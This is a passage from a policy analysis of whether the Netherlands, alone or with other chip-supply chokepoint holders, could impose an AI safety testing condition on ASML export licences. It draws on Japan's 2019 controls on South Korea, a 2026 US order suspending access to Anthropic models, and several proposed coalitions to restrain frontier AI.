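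Some of the substitutes were less independent of Japan than they appeared. Samsung reportedly began buying EUV photoresist from a Belgian plant owned by a joint venture between JSR, a Japanese company, and the Belgian research institute imec. In the third quarter of 2019, South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium were more than ten times as high as the benchmark implied. But they had been worth less than 4 million dollars in 2018, when imports from Japan were worth almost 400 million. In an earlier presentation of the research, Makioka and Zhang (2023) reported that Japanese hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States had risen by more than 90 per cent just as South Korea started buying more from there, so some of the Japanese product may have reached South Korea through the United States.

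Japanese companies also expanded inside South Korea. Makioka and Zhang examined the accounts of four of them and found that average sales by their South Korean subsidiaries were 56 per cent higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018. They also found that the subsidiaries doubled their capital investment in 2019. Sales by the parent companies in Japan fell each year, by more than 10 per cent in 2021. Makioka and Zhang call the evidence "only suggestive" because it covers four companies whose South Korean sales were already growing before the dispute. The finding about relocation that CSIS credits to the World Bank probably comes from this research, which they presented at the Bank.

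Japan's export licences cover only goods that leave Japan. If production did move abroad, Japan lost sales and also legal authority over more of what its suppliers made for South Korea. It still had the best suppliers in 2023.

### The WTO complaint and the settlement

South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization in September 2019. It paused the case in November, when it also kept the intelligence agreement in force, and resumed it in June 2020. No panel ever ruled on it, so the case does not settle whether the security exception in world trade law covers licensing that a government tightens during a political dispute. A ruling on that question would have been useful for assessing the test condition.

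By May 2020 South Korea said it had corrected the weaknesses in its export controls that Japan had complained about, but Japan kept the restrictions for almost three more years. On 6 March 2023 Seoul proposed that South Korean companies, instead of the Japanese ones, compensate the victims of forced labour. The same day the two trade ministries agreed to discuss restoring the arrangements in place before July 2019, and South Korea paused its WTO case, according to Inquirer's *S.Korea to halt WTO dispute process while discussing Japan’s export curbs*. Ten days later Japan restored the bulk licences for all three materials, and South Korea agreed to withdraw the complaint.

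METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) gives a different reason, that South Korea had improved its licensing authority and its rules for the three materials. Both explanations may be partly true, but the dates fit the compensation proposal much better.

The South Korean government in office in 2019 did not give way on compensation in the nearly three years it had left. Seoul gave Tokyo much of what it wanted only under a new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who wanted closer relations with Japan. *The Return of Shuttle Diplomacy* (Lee and Lim, 2023) attributes the breakthrough to Yoon's political decision on compensation. The controls may have added to the reasons for a settlement, but by then South Korea had lived with them for more than three years and had already replaced part of the supply.

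Japan imposed the 2019 controls on South Korea under its own law and over its own grievance, and it would have done so whatever Washington wanted. It kept them for three years and eight months, though this was only a mild test of whether it could sustain them, because the United States disliked the quarrel but did not try to defeat the controls.

### What the Korean case suggests for a safety condition

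A US ally can restrict supplies that another ally's chip industry needs, and Washington may not stop it. The chance that Japan would refuse a sale or delay it for a long time was enough to make Samsung look for other suppliers, so Japan didn't have to refuse many sales to cause alarm. The Dutch could probably get TSMC's attention in the same way by reviewing licences slowly.

But the South Korean reaction is also a warning, because temporary controls on three chemicals led to a seven-year spending programme, and customers kept some of their new suppliers after the controls ended. EUV machines would be far harder to replace, since purifying a known chemical takes months or a few years, while developing a rival lithography machine would probably take well over a decade. A Dutch condition would therefore leave TSMC with fewer alternatives than Samsung had, though Taiwan's government might start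 funding new ones just as quickly.

Japan's vagueness about its purpose probably prolonged the dispute. METI said it wanted better export management, most people in South Korea thought it wanted the court ruling undone, and meeting the stated demand did not end the controls. A buyer that cannot tell what would satisfy the supplier has good reason to look for other suppliers. The test condition would be clearer than Japan's demands if the Dutch published exactly what developers had to report, who would test them and what would count as compliance.

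Japan's controls on South Korea are a fairly close comparison for Dutch conditions on TSMC, because in neither case is the buyer's government the supplier's senior ally. The comparison does not hold further along the chain, for Nvidia and OpenAI, which are American. South Korea supplied Japan with useful goods, but it did not guarantee Japan's defence, own a crucial part of its chemical industry or claim legal authority over its exports. The United States guarantees Dutch defence through NATO, Cymer's light sources for Dutch machines come from San Diego, and American export rules already cover some of those machines.

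South Korea's most effective response was to threaten to end the intelligence agreement, because that brought in the United States, which both countries depended on. If the United States itself objected to an ally's controls, there would be no stronger ally to urge restraint on both sides. The American government would also be defending its own companies, whereas in 2019 it was trying to stop two partners from quarrelling.

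### The 23 kinds of chipmaking tools

The 2023 controls originated with the United States, which reportedly reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment that January. At the end of March, Japan announced that it would require export licences for 23 kinds of equipment, and the rules took effect on 23 July. They covered a wider range of machines than the first Dutch order, including cleaning, etching and lithography tools, and 11 of the 23 kinds were for depositing thin films. Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, competes with the American companies that the United States had restricted in October 2022.

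Japan imposed its 2023 controls on chipmaking tools under its existing trade law. Unlike the American controls, which name China as a destination, Japan's require licences for every destination, with simpler procedures for friendly countries. The Japanese government said it was not targeting any particular country. Most of the effect falls on China, the largest customer outside the friendly group, but Japan can present the controls to Beijing as a general rule about sensitive goods.

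American officials generally presume they will refuse applications to export advanced tools to Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips. Japan announced no such presumption and decides case by case. That lets METI approve a tool for a Chinese factory making older chips without justifying an exception, but Washington cannot tell from the rules alone how strict Japan will be. According to CSIS, no ally has publicly restricted sales to named Chinese chip and AI companies as the United States has.

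The widest gap between American and Japanese controls is in servicing. American rules bar Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from maintaining equipment in China's most advanced factories. ChinaTalk reports that Japan, like the Netherlands, still lets its companies do so, even for machines they could no longer sell there. Servicing can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income. The Japanese company Gigaphoton also supplies replacement lasers for DUV machines, so Japanese policy affects how long some of ASML's machines in China keep running.

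A ban on servicing might achieve less than its American supporters hope. Many of the service engineers are Chinese, and some work for subcontractors, so they could continue the work under another employer. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers, though ChinaTalk notes that a Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply lasers.

### Japan's position in 2026

Since 2023, Japan has added more items to its control list, including advanced chipmaking tools, through a cabinet order that took effect on 28 May 2025. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is the MATCH Act?*, found no further amendment aimed at chipmaking equipment in METI's record of changes for 2026, as of 4 October. Japan was therefore keeping its controls but had not adopted the servicing ban that American legislators want.

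Japan has a lot to lose if the US Congress passes the MATCH Act. Michael Baumgartner, the congressman who introduced the bill in the House, says chipmaking equipment is Japan's second-largest export to China. The version that a House committee approved in April 2026 would let American officials end Japanese toolmakers' exemption from American licence requirements. Officials would also have to consider controls on particular components, including DUV light sources and electrostatic chucks, the plates that hold a wafer in place with an electric charge. Japanese companies make both, so the bill could affect small suppliers as well as Tokyo Electron.

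Japan was legally independent in 2023, since it wrote its own control list and its own officials decide on licences. ChinaTalk reports that both Japan and the Netherlands have quietly accepted American use of the foreign direct product rule against the smuggling of banned tools through other countries, so neither rejects American authority in every case. Japan's motives were mixed at best. It had its own reasons to worry about Chinese military technology, but it acted nine months after the United States, and after Washington had asked it to.

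Almost all the evidence on whether Japan can maintain its own policy comes from servicing chipmaking tools, where it has kept its rules unchanged despite American pressure. Like the Dutch government, Japan was protecting work that its own companies wanted to keep. Japanese toolmakers would have no such reason to support a safety condition on sales to TSMC.

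## Consent and retaliation when the senior ally objects

Japan kept its controls on South Korea for more than three years, but Washington only urged the two allies to settle and never penalised Japan for the controls. The endurance premise is more demanding for the Netherlands, which must withstand any US response to the test condition for as long as the condition takes to work. That means more than a year, because withholding a machine reduces the supply of AI chips only about a year later.

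### What American consent could mean

Strictly, consent is permission without which an act is unlawful. ASML needs such consent from the United States for at least the American parts and technology in its EUV machines, but the Dutch government does not need it to add a condition to its own export licence.

Consent can also mean that Washington does not object. Governments usually give this kind of consent by doing nothing, as the United States did when it took no trade measures against Japan in 2019. Such consent has no legal force, and the government can withdraw it without notice.

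An ally may have every legal right to a policy and still drop it because American retaliation would do too much damage. The power to retaliate is not a right of consent, but it explains why allies seek American approval that the law does not require. The sovereignty the Dutch trade minister claimed in 2022 was real in Dutch law, but it did not reduce the damage the United States could do.

### Structural power and weaponised interdependence

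Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distinguished two kinds of power. Relational power is the ability to get another state to do something it would not otherwise do. Structural power, in the definition Dylan quotes, is "the power to decide how things shall be done". Strange located it in four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge.

The Netherlands has relational power over TSMC because it can withhold a machine that TSMC needs. The United States is strong in all four structures. It guarantees Dutch defence, designs most AI chips, issues the currency used in much of world trade, and is home to the leading AI developers. In a dispute over lithography, it can therefore respond in another field where the Dutch have no good reply. Dylan calls this advantage escalation dominance.

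In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a related mechanism, which they named weaponised interdependence. Global networks such as financial messaging tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to cut others off from the network or to monitor the traffic passing through it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises these uses as the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect.

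A reporting condition is an attempt at the panopticon effect, in which a state gathers information through a network hub it controls, and the Netherlands is badly placed for it. ASML can see which factories have its machines and roughly how hard they run them, but nothing about the models that developers train on the chips. The Dutch would be using their control over chipmaking machines to ask for information about large training runs that is held by cloud companies, most of which are under American authority.

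Akimitsu cites a formal model by Clayton and colleagues (2026) in which a dominant state coordinates threats across several economic relationships. A small state might tolerate losing one supplier or market, but losing several at once is much harder to bear, so the dominant state can demand more than it could with any single threat.

These theories describe what the United States can do, but they are less useful for predicting when it will do it. Biden's officials could have overridden the Dutch in 2022 but chose not to, mainly for the sake of the alliance.

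### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan draws three conditions from the Dutch case. A middle power has leverage if the leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power controls, if losing access would hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and if the middle power can withstand escalation for long enough. Escalation may be vertical, within the same supply chain, or horizontal, in another field such as finance or security.

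EUV lithography meets the first condition better than almost any other product. The second is harder to judge, partly because it leaves out how much each side cares about the outcome. Suppose that the Dutch would accept a total loss of V(NL) to keep the condition and lose C(NL) a month while the dispute lasts, and that the corresponding American figures are V(US) and C(US). Each side gives up when its losses reach its limit, so the Dutch outlast the Americans only if

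V(NL) ÷ C(NL) > V(US) ÷ C(US)

If the United States lost twice as much each month as its ally but valued winning three times as much, Washington would hold out longer. A small state can also win while losing more each month if it cares enough about the outcome and the larger state does not.

Dylan puts ASML's output at around 70 EUV machines a year. At roughly 200 million euros each, they bring in 14 billion euros, about 30 per cent of ASML's sales at the rate of late 2026. Assuming two in five go to Taiwan, halting those deliveries would delay 5.6 billion euros of sales a year, or 12 per cent of the total. That would be a serious loss, but it would not come close to destroying the company. The loss might also be smaller, because ASML could offer the machines to Intel or to TSMC's plants in Arizona, which need no Dutch licence.

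Redirecting machines in this way would make the dispute easier to endure for the Dutch, but also for Washington, which has been trying to bring chipmaking to the United States. The United States would face a shortage only to the extent that factories in Arizona could not take over the work in time.

### What Washington could withhold

Stopping shipments of light sources from San Diego would hurt ASML most. Once its stocks ran out, it could not finish any EUV machines, and 30 per cent of its sales would be at risk instead of 12. But Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants would not get machines either, so an American government would probably try other measures first.

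Tariffs cost the United States less, though American importers would pay them. In January 2026 President Trump threatened higher tariffs on several European countries, including the Netherlands, for opposing his plan to annex Greenland, then backed down. Ghori, in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI’s future*, takes this as evidence of the limits of coercion between allies. But it is one case, and threatening several countries at once may have stiffened their resistance. Trump now has fewer ways to impose tariffs quickly, because the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law he had used for many of them does not authorise tariffs. The remaining laws generally require an investigation first or limit the rate and duration.

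Washington could restrict AI chips faster. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security filed on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The bureau cited the risk of diversion to China, so it was not punishing these countries for a policy. But the rule exempts buyers with American headquarters, subject to reporting. A similar rule for the Netherlands could cut off Dutch companies and universities while Microsoft's Dutch data centres kept receiving chips.

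The Dutch depend on the United States most for defence. They fly American F-35 fighters, which need American parts and software, and they rely on NATO against Russia. Van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, writes that in the talks over DUV machines the US government "even put its support to Ukraine on the negotiation table". The claim is uncertain, because Van der Lugt gives no source and none of the former officials whom Dylan quotes mentions it. But American negotiators would not need to make the threat aloud, because any Dutch minister considering a quarrel with Washington during a war in Europe would think of it anyway.

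### The model cut-off of June 2026

For eighteen days in June 2026, nobody outside the United States could use the two most capable models from the American developer Anthropic, and for most of that time hardly anyone inside could either. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

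Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Some early testers of the preview version, including the American company Cisco, kept their access while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). On 26 June the department let a group of trusted organisations, all American, use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions.

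Allies regained access more slowly. The EU agency obtained Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the first selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). The EU's negotiations with Anthropic may have caused part of that delay.

The order was not retaliation, since allied governments had done nothing to provoke it and American customers lost the models too. According to an administration official cited in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), the department acted because another company claimed to have got round Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The episode is therefore good evidence of how fast Washington can act, but weak evidence that it would use model access to punish an ally.

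The United States could aim a second order more precisely. Blocking one country's customers is much easier than finding every foreign national, so an order against the Netherlands alone would not force Anthropic to shut down at home. The department also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Losing access would matter most for computer security. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reports that in a government test Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. A country without access to such models could not use them to find its own weaknesses before others did.

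The order also weakens the test condition directly. Under the older reading of American export rules, outside testers who only put questions to a finished model needed no licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had said in three published opinions that remote use of software was not an export. The June letter treated it as one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the department's authority novel and notes that Congress was still considering a bill to grant the power explicitly. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the department's reading holds, Washington can stop foreign testers without a new law, and the Dutch would have to accept American ones.

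### What the Netherlands has on its side

The Netherlands might withstand American pressure because a stoppage would harm the American companies that rely on TSMC. The chip shortage would develop slowly, but a credible halt to EUV deliveries would probably cut the share prices of American chip and cloud companies on the day it was announced. Their executives would call the White House that afternoon, and they might well ask for a settlement if the alternative was a long fight over a form they could fill in.

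Dutch law gives the Netherlands less leverage than this argument requires. EUV machines can go to the United States without a Dutch licence, so a Dutch minister cannot directly threaten Intel's or Micron's supply.

Ghori points to another form of pressure. The United States needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines out of China, and even a hint that this cooperation was conditional would worry Washington. But the bureau could take back control of the mid-range machines with a short amendment, as it did in 2023. Such a hint would also give the sponsors of the MATCH Act their best argument. And a government that justified its condition by the dangers of advanced AI would look inconsistent if it offered China the means to build it.

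The EU's anti-coercion instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, was designed for such disputes. It defines coercion as a non-EU country applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state change a decision that is theirs to make. Tariffs imposed to end a Dutch licence condition would fit that definition well. An order cutting off AI models might fit, though Washington would call it a security measure, but a cut in military support would not.

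The Commission investigates, and the member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists. The Commission then tries to negotiate. It can respond with tariffs, export restrictions or limits on access to public contracts only if negotiation fails. The process could take most of a year, about as long as the Dutch would already be waiting for their own pressure to work.

Other member states would also have to want the instrument. In 2024, after the United States claimed authority over mid-range DUV machines, Van der Lugt called for it, arguing that the dispute had become a matter of trade and so of EU competence. Van der Lugt also recalls that the largest member states had been more worried about what American subsidies were doing to their car industries, and saw ASML as something to bargain with.

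European support was stronger in November 2026. The Dutch trade minister was working with the Commission, Germany and France against the MATCH Act, and planned to consider EU countermeasures if it passed, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). Those governments were defending a European company's sales. They would have less reason to support a condition that the Dutch had devised alone and that restricted the same company.

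### Three states that acted on their own

#### The Netherlands and Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. He used a 1952 law that no predecessor had invoked and said that Nexperia's management was putting European supplies and knowledge at risk. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive at about the same time. The Dutch acted under their own law, but American pressure may have influenced the decision. Court papers later showed that American officials had told them in June that the chief executive would probably have to go if Nexperia was to escape American restrictions on its owner.

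China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in China. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its products to China for packaging. The chips are simple and cost a few cents each, but carmakers could not finish vehicles without them. Within a month, Honda was cutting production in North America. China began to allow exemptions after Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, fifty days after issuing it, but the court's measures stayed in place.

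The Dutch had jurisdiction over the head office but did not control the step that mattered most to customers. China found that weakness in four days, and the United States and China settled much of the matter without the Netherlands. The Dutch are in the same position with ASML, whose light sources they do not control.

China is a rival, however, and an ally would probably show more restraint. Beijing also lost little by stopping exports of cheap transistors from a company in a dispute with its Chinese owner, but the United States would find it much harder to withhold its inputs to EUV machines without harming itself.

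#### Taiwan and South Africa

In September 2025 Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to sell 47 chip products to South Africa. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and pressed it to leave the capital, Pretoria, for Johannesburg. Two days later Taiwan suspended the plan because South Africa had asked for talks. The rule had not yet taken effect, so it had not stopped any shipments.

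South Africa buys few chips from Taiwan, and its government responded that it supplies metals such as palladium that chipmakers need. Taiwan got talks but, at the time, no change in South Africa's position. The case shows that a small state can use a chokepoint to get attention quickly, but very little about whether it can keep such a measure in place, because Taiwan dropped this one before it hurt anyone and Washington had no stake in the dispute.

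#### New Zealand's nuclear ban

The best example of a junior ally keeping a policy despite US retaliation comes from outside the chip industry. In 1984 New Zealand's new government barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports. The US Navy would not confirm or deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons, so in 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by a destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*. The United States ended joint exercises, cut back intelligence sharing and in 1986 suspended its security guarantee, but it did not impose trade sanctions. New Zealand wrote the ban into law in 1987 and still has it.

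Like the test condition, New Zealand's ban was a rule about safety and principle that a small ally attached to something the United States wanted. New Zealand could endure the American response because it had no threatening neighbour and its voters cared a great deal about the ban. The ban also did little harm to the United States, whose ships could sail elsewhere. The Netherlands is closer to Russia, and its condition would apply inside American companies' own data centres.

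### The test condition under three American attitudes

The outcome depends on what Washington wants and on how much the condition demands. A mild condition would require only reports of large training runs. A severe one would limit training itself, for example by capping the computing power a developer may use for one model. The test condition, which requires outside testing, falls between the two but closer to the mild one.

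**Washington might welcome the conditions.** On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked AI companies to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of testing before release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. Officials who wanted more than voluntary testing might be glad of a Dutch requirement that they could not get through Congress. Some companies might not mind either. Anthropic, for example, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair legal process.

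If Washington welcomed the condition, the Dutch would face no retaliation, at least for a time. American policy on Mythos 5 went from prohibition to release in less than three weeks, so a Dutch government could not count on the same welcome a year later. Washington would welcome a severe condition only if it already wanted to limit training, and in that case it could do so under its own authority. The Dutch condition would mainly help if American leaders wanted a restriction that their successors could not easily repeal.

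**If Washington is indifferent**, a reporting requirement could survive, because it would require only some staff time and information that developers already have. TSMC and Nvidia would dislike the paperwork, but neither would give up a year's growth to avoid it. Washington's indifference would be hard to preserve, however, because the companies bound by the condition have easy access to American officials. It would last only days under a severe condition such as a cap on training, which would threaten the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic and force Washington to take a side.

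Suppose the Dutch announce the mild version even though Washington opposes it. The Commerce Department, perhaps using emergency powers, tells Nvidia and the cloud companies not to sign. TSMC now cannot get the promises it needs for its Taiwanese plants, so ASML sends the next machines to Arizona and loses little revenue. American companies are uncomfortable but not yet short of chips. Washington then threatens tariffs or suggests that Dutch access to the next Anthropic model is under review.

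The Dutch cabinet would have to decide whether reports of training runs were worth the retaliation, given that the EU's AI Act and California's law already produce some of the same information. It would probably settle for a promise of consultation. The Dutch have least reason to fight for the demands that Washington would object to least, so for those demands V(NL) and V(US) in the inequality are both small.

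A severe condition raises both values, but not equally. A Dutch government that believed unlimited training could end in catastrophe might accept heavy losses to prevent it. American leaders regard their lead in AI as a foundation of national power, and they would see a foreign cap on American companies as an advantage for China, whose developers it would not bind. Washington would then have reason to use measures it would otherwise avoid, including withholding the light sources.

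The odds below are rough judgements based on the cases in this section. They assume the Dutch have already imposed the condition and give the chance that it would still be in force two years later.

| | Mild: reports of large training runs | Severe: limits on training |
|---|---|---|
| Washington welcomes it | About 75% | About 40% |
| Washington is indifferent | About 50% | About 10% |
| Washington is opposed | About 15% | Below 5% |

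The 15 per cent figure is the most open to dispute. It would be higher if an AI disaster had just persuaded Dutch voters that the condition mattered, as nuclear testing in the Pacific had persuaded New Zealand voters. It would be lower if the dispute coincided with a crisis on NATO's eastern border.

### The slower cost of buyers looking elsewhere

Even a condition that survived would give buyers a reason to reduce their dependence on the Netherlands. Woodward and Rogoyski write, "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." They compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries the use of GPS in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

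The June order has already begun to drive customers away from American suppliers. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, reports that European leaders had just announced a plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and models when the order confirmed their fears. A second CEPA article describes customers in Europe and Asia turning to other suppliers, and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an obvious alternative. Retaliating against the Dutch by restricting model access would push more customers the same way. That gives Washington a reason to hesitate, though a weak one if it cared strongly about the dispute.

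The same mechanism would work against ASML, but much more slowly, because a rival lithography machine would probably take well over a decade to develop, whereas a customer can change AI models in an afternoon. Buyers can also adapt without a rival machine. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made up for its limited hardware partly with more efficient methods. Developers who disliked a Dutch condition on new chips could likewise get more out of the chips they already had.

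How quickly buyers leave depends partly on how predictable the terms are. The June order came without published criteria, so nobody could plan around it. TSMC would have the same problem if Dutch ministers could add to its duties with every licence. Any loss of customers would show up in ASML's orders long after the ministers who imposed the condition had left office, so the company is more likely than the cabinet to resist it from the start. In 2024, after ASML hinted that it might expand abroad, the government promised 2.5 billion euros for the region around the company's headquarters.

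## Whether several chokepoint holders could do it together

The Dutch government would face the American response alone if it imposed the test condition by itself. If Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined it, the five would share the effects of that response, and the United States would be in dispute with most of its partners in the chip industry at once. How much this would help depends on the premise.

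Cooperation would add least to control, because ASML has no rival, though other holders could make a refusal hurt sooner. A treaty among the holders would strengthen authority. The EU's dual-use regulation lists international commitments among the considerations for a licence, so a Dutch minister could defend a condition required by treaty more easily than a national experiment. Reach would improve mainly if Taiwan joined, because it can license the chips themselves. The no-override premise would be no stronger in law, since a US ban on American companies accepting foreign safety terms would work as well against five governments as against one, although it would harm the United States more. Endurance would depend on which governments joined and whether they stayed.

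### What each holder would add

The Netherlands could contribute its control over EUV machines, but it can set terms only for those going to places such as Taiwan and South Korea, because EU law already permits exports to the United States.

If Germany joined, the group would gain little new power to block sales, because Zeiss and Trumpf sell their mirrors and lasers to ASML inside the EU, where export licences do not apply. Germany's vote would matter more, because the member states decide by qualified majority whether to use the anti-coercion instrument, and Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population. German support would also make it easier for the Commission to take lithography equipment out of the general authorisation for the United States.

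Japan could close the American gap without waiting for Brussels. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) name Shin-Etsu Chemical, SUMCO and Tokyo Electron as leading firms in chip materials and wafer-processing equipment. Factories in Arizona and Oregon use up photoresist and wafers continuously, whoever made their machines, and photoresist does not keep for long. Japan can also require individual licences for sales to the United States on its own authority. However, the rule that licence conditions must be the minimum necessary to carry out the permitted export weakens its position.

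If South Korea took part, the conditions would take effect faster and target AI chips more precisely. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Micron, the only other supplier, had effectively sold out by the end of 2025. TSMC adds the memory late in production, so a stoppage would cut the output of AI chips within months. The memory goes almost entirely into AI processors and similar chips, so TSMC could not get round a condition on it by moving phone chips to other machines.

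Taiwan would add the most. It could license finished AI chips from every TSMC factory on the island, so only one sale would separate Nvidia from the government setting the terms. But Taiwan relies on American arms and support against China, and its chip industry is part of the reason it gets them. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes TSMC as a shield that Taipei can use. If Taiwan used the same chips to impose terms on American companies, it would weaken the American interest in protecting it. Most governments also do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would need a special form of membership in any joint arrangement, like the one it has at the WTO.

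| Holder | Main contribution | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines | No say over sales to the United States |
| Germany | Votes in the EU | Little legal power over sales within the EU |
| Japan | Materials that every advanced factory needs | Narrow licensing law, American troops |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | American troops, factories in China that need American tools |
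| Taiwan | The AI chips | Dependence on the United States against China |

### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed plan for middle powers to act together goes much further than the test condition. It is a 2025 paper on how they may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* attributes the plan to Conjecture and ControlAI, which campaign on AI risk. Gabriel Alfour, one of the plan's co-authors, thinks a single Western country could once have led such an effort, but that one acting alone is hardly conceivable now.

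Members would put comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict purchases of AI services from non-members. They would also agree in advance which kinds of AI research cross a red line. A state that crossed one would first face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence by arguing that the most dangerous research amounts to an armed attack. All members would escalate together to make it harder for the punished state to retaliate against just one of them.

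The agreement would enter into force once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Its proponents want a group that is large enough to put pressure on a superpower but can form without one. They also want governments to be able to sign without taking on the full burden while the group is still weak.

The population requirement is the harder part of that rule to meet. On 2025 figures, at market exchange rates, the five chokepoint holders produce roughly 11 per cent of world GDP and have less than 4 per cent of the world's people. The whole EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have about 30 per cent of GDP but only about 10 per cent of population. The agreement therefore could not start unless India joined, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil did. These countries control none of the chokepoints,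 and their governments tend to worry more about getting access to AI than about restraining it.

The waiting period also has a drawback for the chokepoint holders, because the United States would know who had signed and could start making offers before the members had any obligations to each other.

### Verification without the superpowers

For checking compliance, the plan cites a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's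 threshold, and a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would reach it in about seven hours. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

MIRI's treaty assumes that the United States and China lead it. Without them, inspectors would have no right to enter most of the data centres they needed to inspect, since American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A middle-power coalition could inspect its own data centres and use TSMC's sales records to estimate how many chips each buyer had bought. It would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and electricity consumption to judge whether an American laboratory had crossed a red line, and then use that evidence to decide whether to impose an embargo.

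The restrictions would also hurt the members badly. Nvidia and other American companies are TSMC's largest customers, so if Taiwan joined and the United States stayed out, TSMC would lose most of its AI business at once. But the test condition lets the chips through on terms a developer could meet with reports and tests.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a coalition that the United States would lead. The name recalls Eisenhower's 1953 speech "Atoms for Peace", which prepared the way for international control of nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

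- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, for example by testing models for dangerous capabilities before release and monitoring the largest users of compute.
- They would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries. Those countries could choose among subsidised models, dedicated computing capacity, training and cash.
- They would keep non-members from building or obtaining high-risk systems, through security rules for model weights and export controls on chips and possibly cloud computing.

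An international body would write common standards, and each member would turn them into national law. The body's experts would inspect members, and members would also assess one another. A state that ignored the standards would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

This design solves the problem of reach, because the American government would regulate OpenAI directly and nobody would have to pass a safety term from ASML to TSMC to Nvidia. It would also remove the danger of American retaliation. But the test condition would lose the independence it was meant to have, and the design leaves open what happens if the United States breaks its own commitments. O'Keefe wants procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", and names harmonised rules and peer review as ways to make members comply. If those failed, the Netherlands and Taiwan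 would have to cut off the country that leads the arrangement, which would put them in the same position as a coalition formed without the United States.

O'Keefe also warns that a member could leave and keep the chips or model weights it had received, so benefits have to be shared in a way that withstands defections. He assumes that states will regulate their own AI companies in good faith, though he acknowledges that they may go easy on national champions for security reasons. The proposal dates from July 2024, when the United States was taking part in AI safety summits organised by its allies, first Britain and then South Korea. American policy now relies on voluntary testing, so the United States, the proposed leader, would first have to adopt binding rules at home.

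### Would the members stay together?

Leicht admires how honestly the Conjecture and ControlAI plan describes what coercing a superpower would take, and thinks it shows why the attempt would fail. He writes that the plan has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". In a later essay, *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) develops the point for a coalition to build a frontier model. He imagines the United States offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse. He also thinks South Korea and Japan would be unlikely to join reliably, because they need American security guarantees. He sees the EU, Canada and Australia as the coalition's likely founders.

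A safety coalition of the same countries would include only two of the five chokepoint holders, the Netherlands and Germany. It would therefore have almost the same power to withhold supplies as the Netherlands has now. Its advantage over the Netherlands alone would be more money, larger markets and broader political support.

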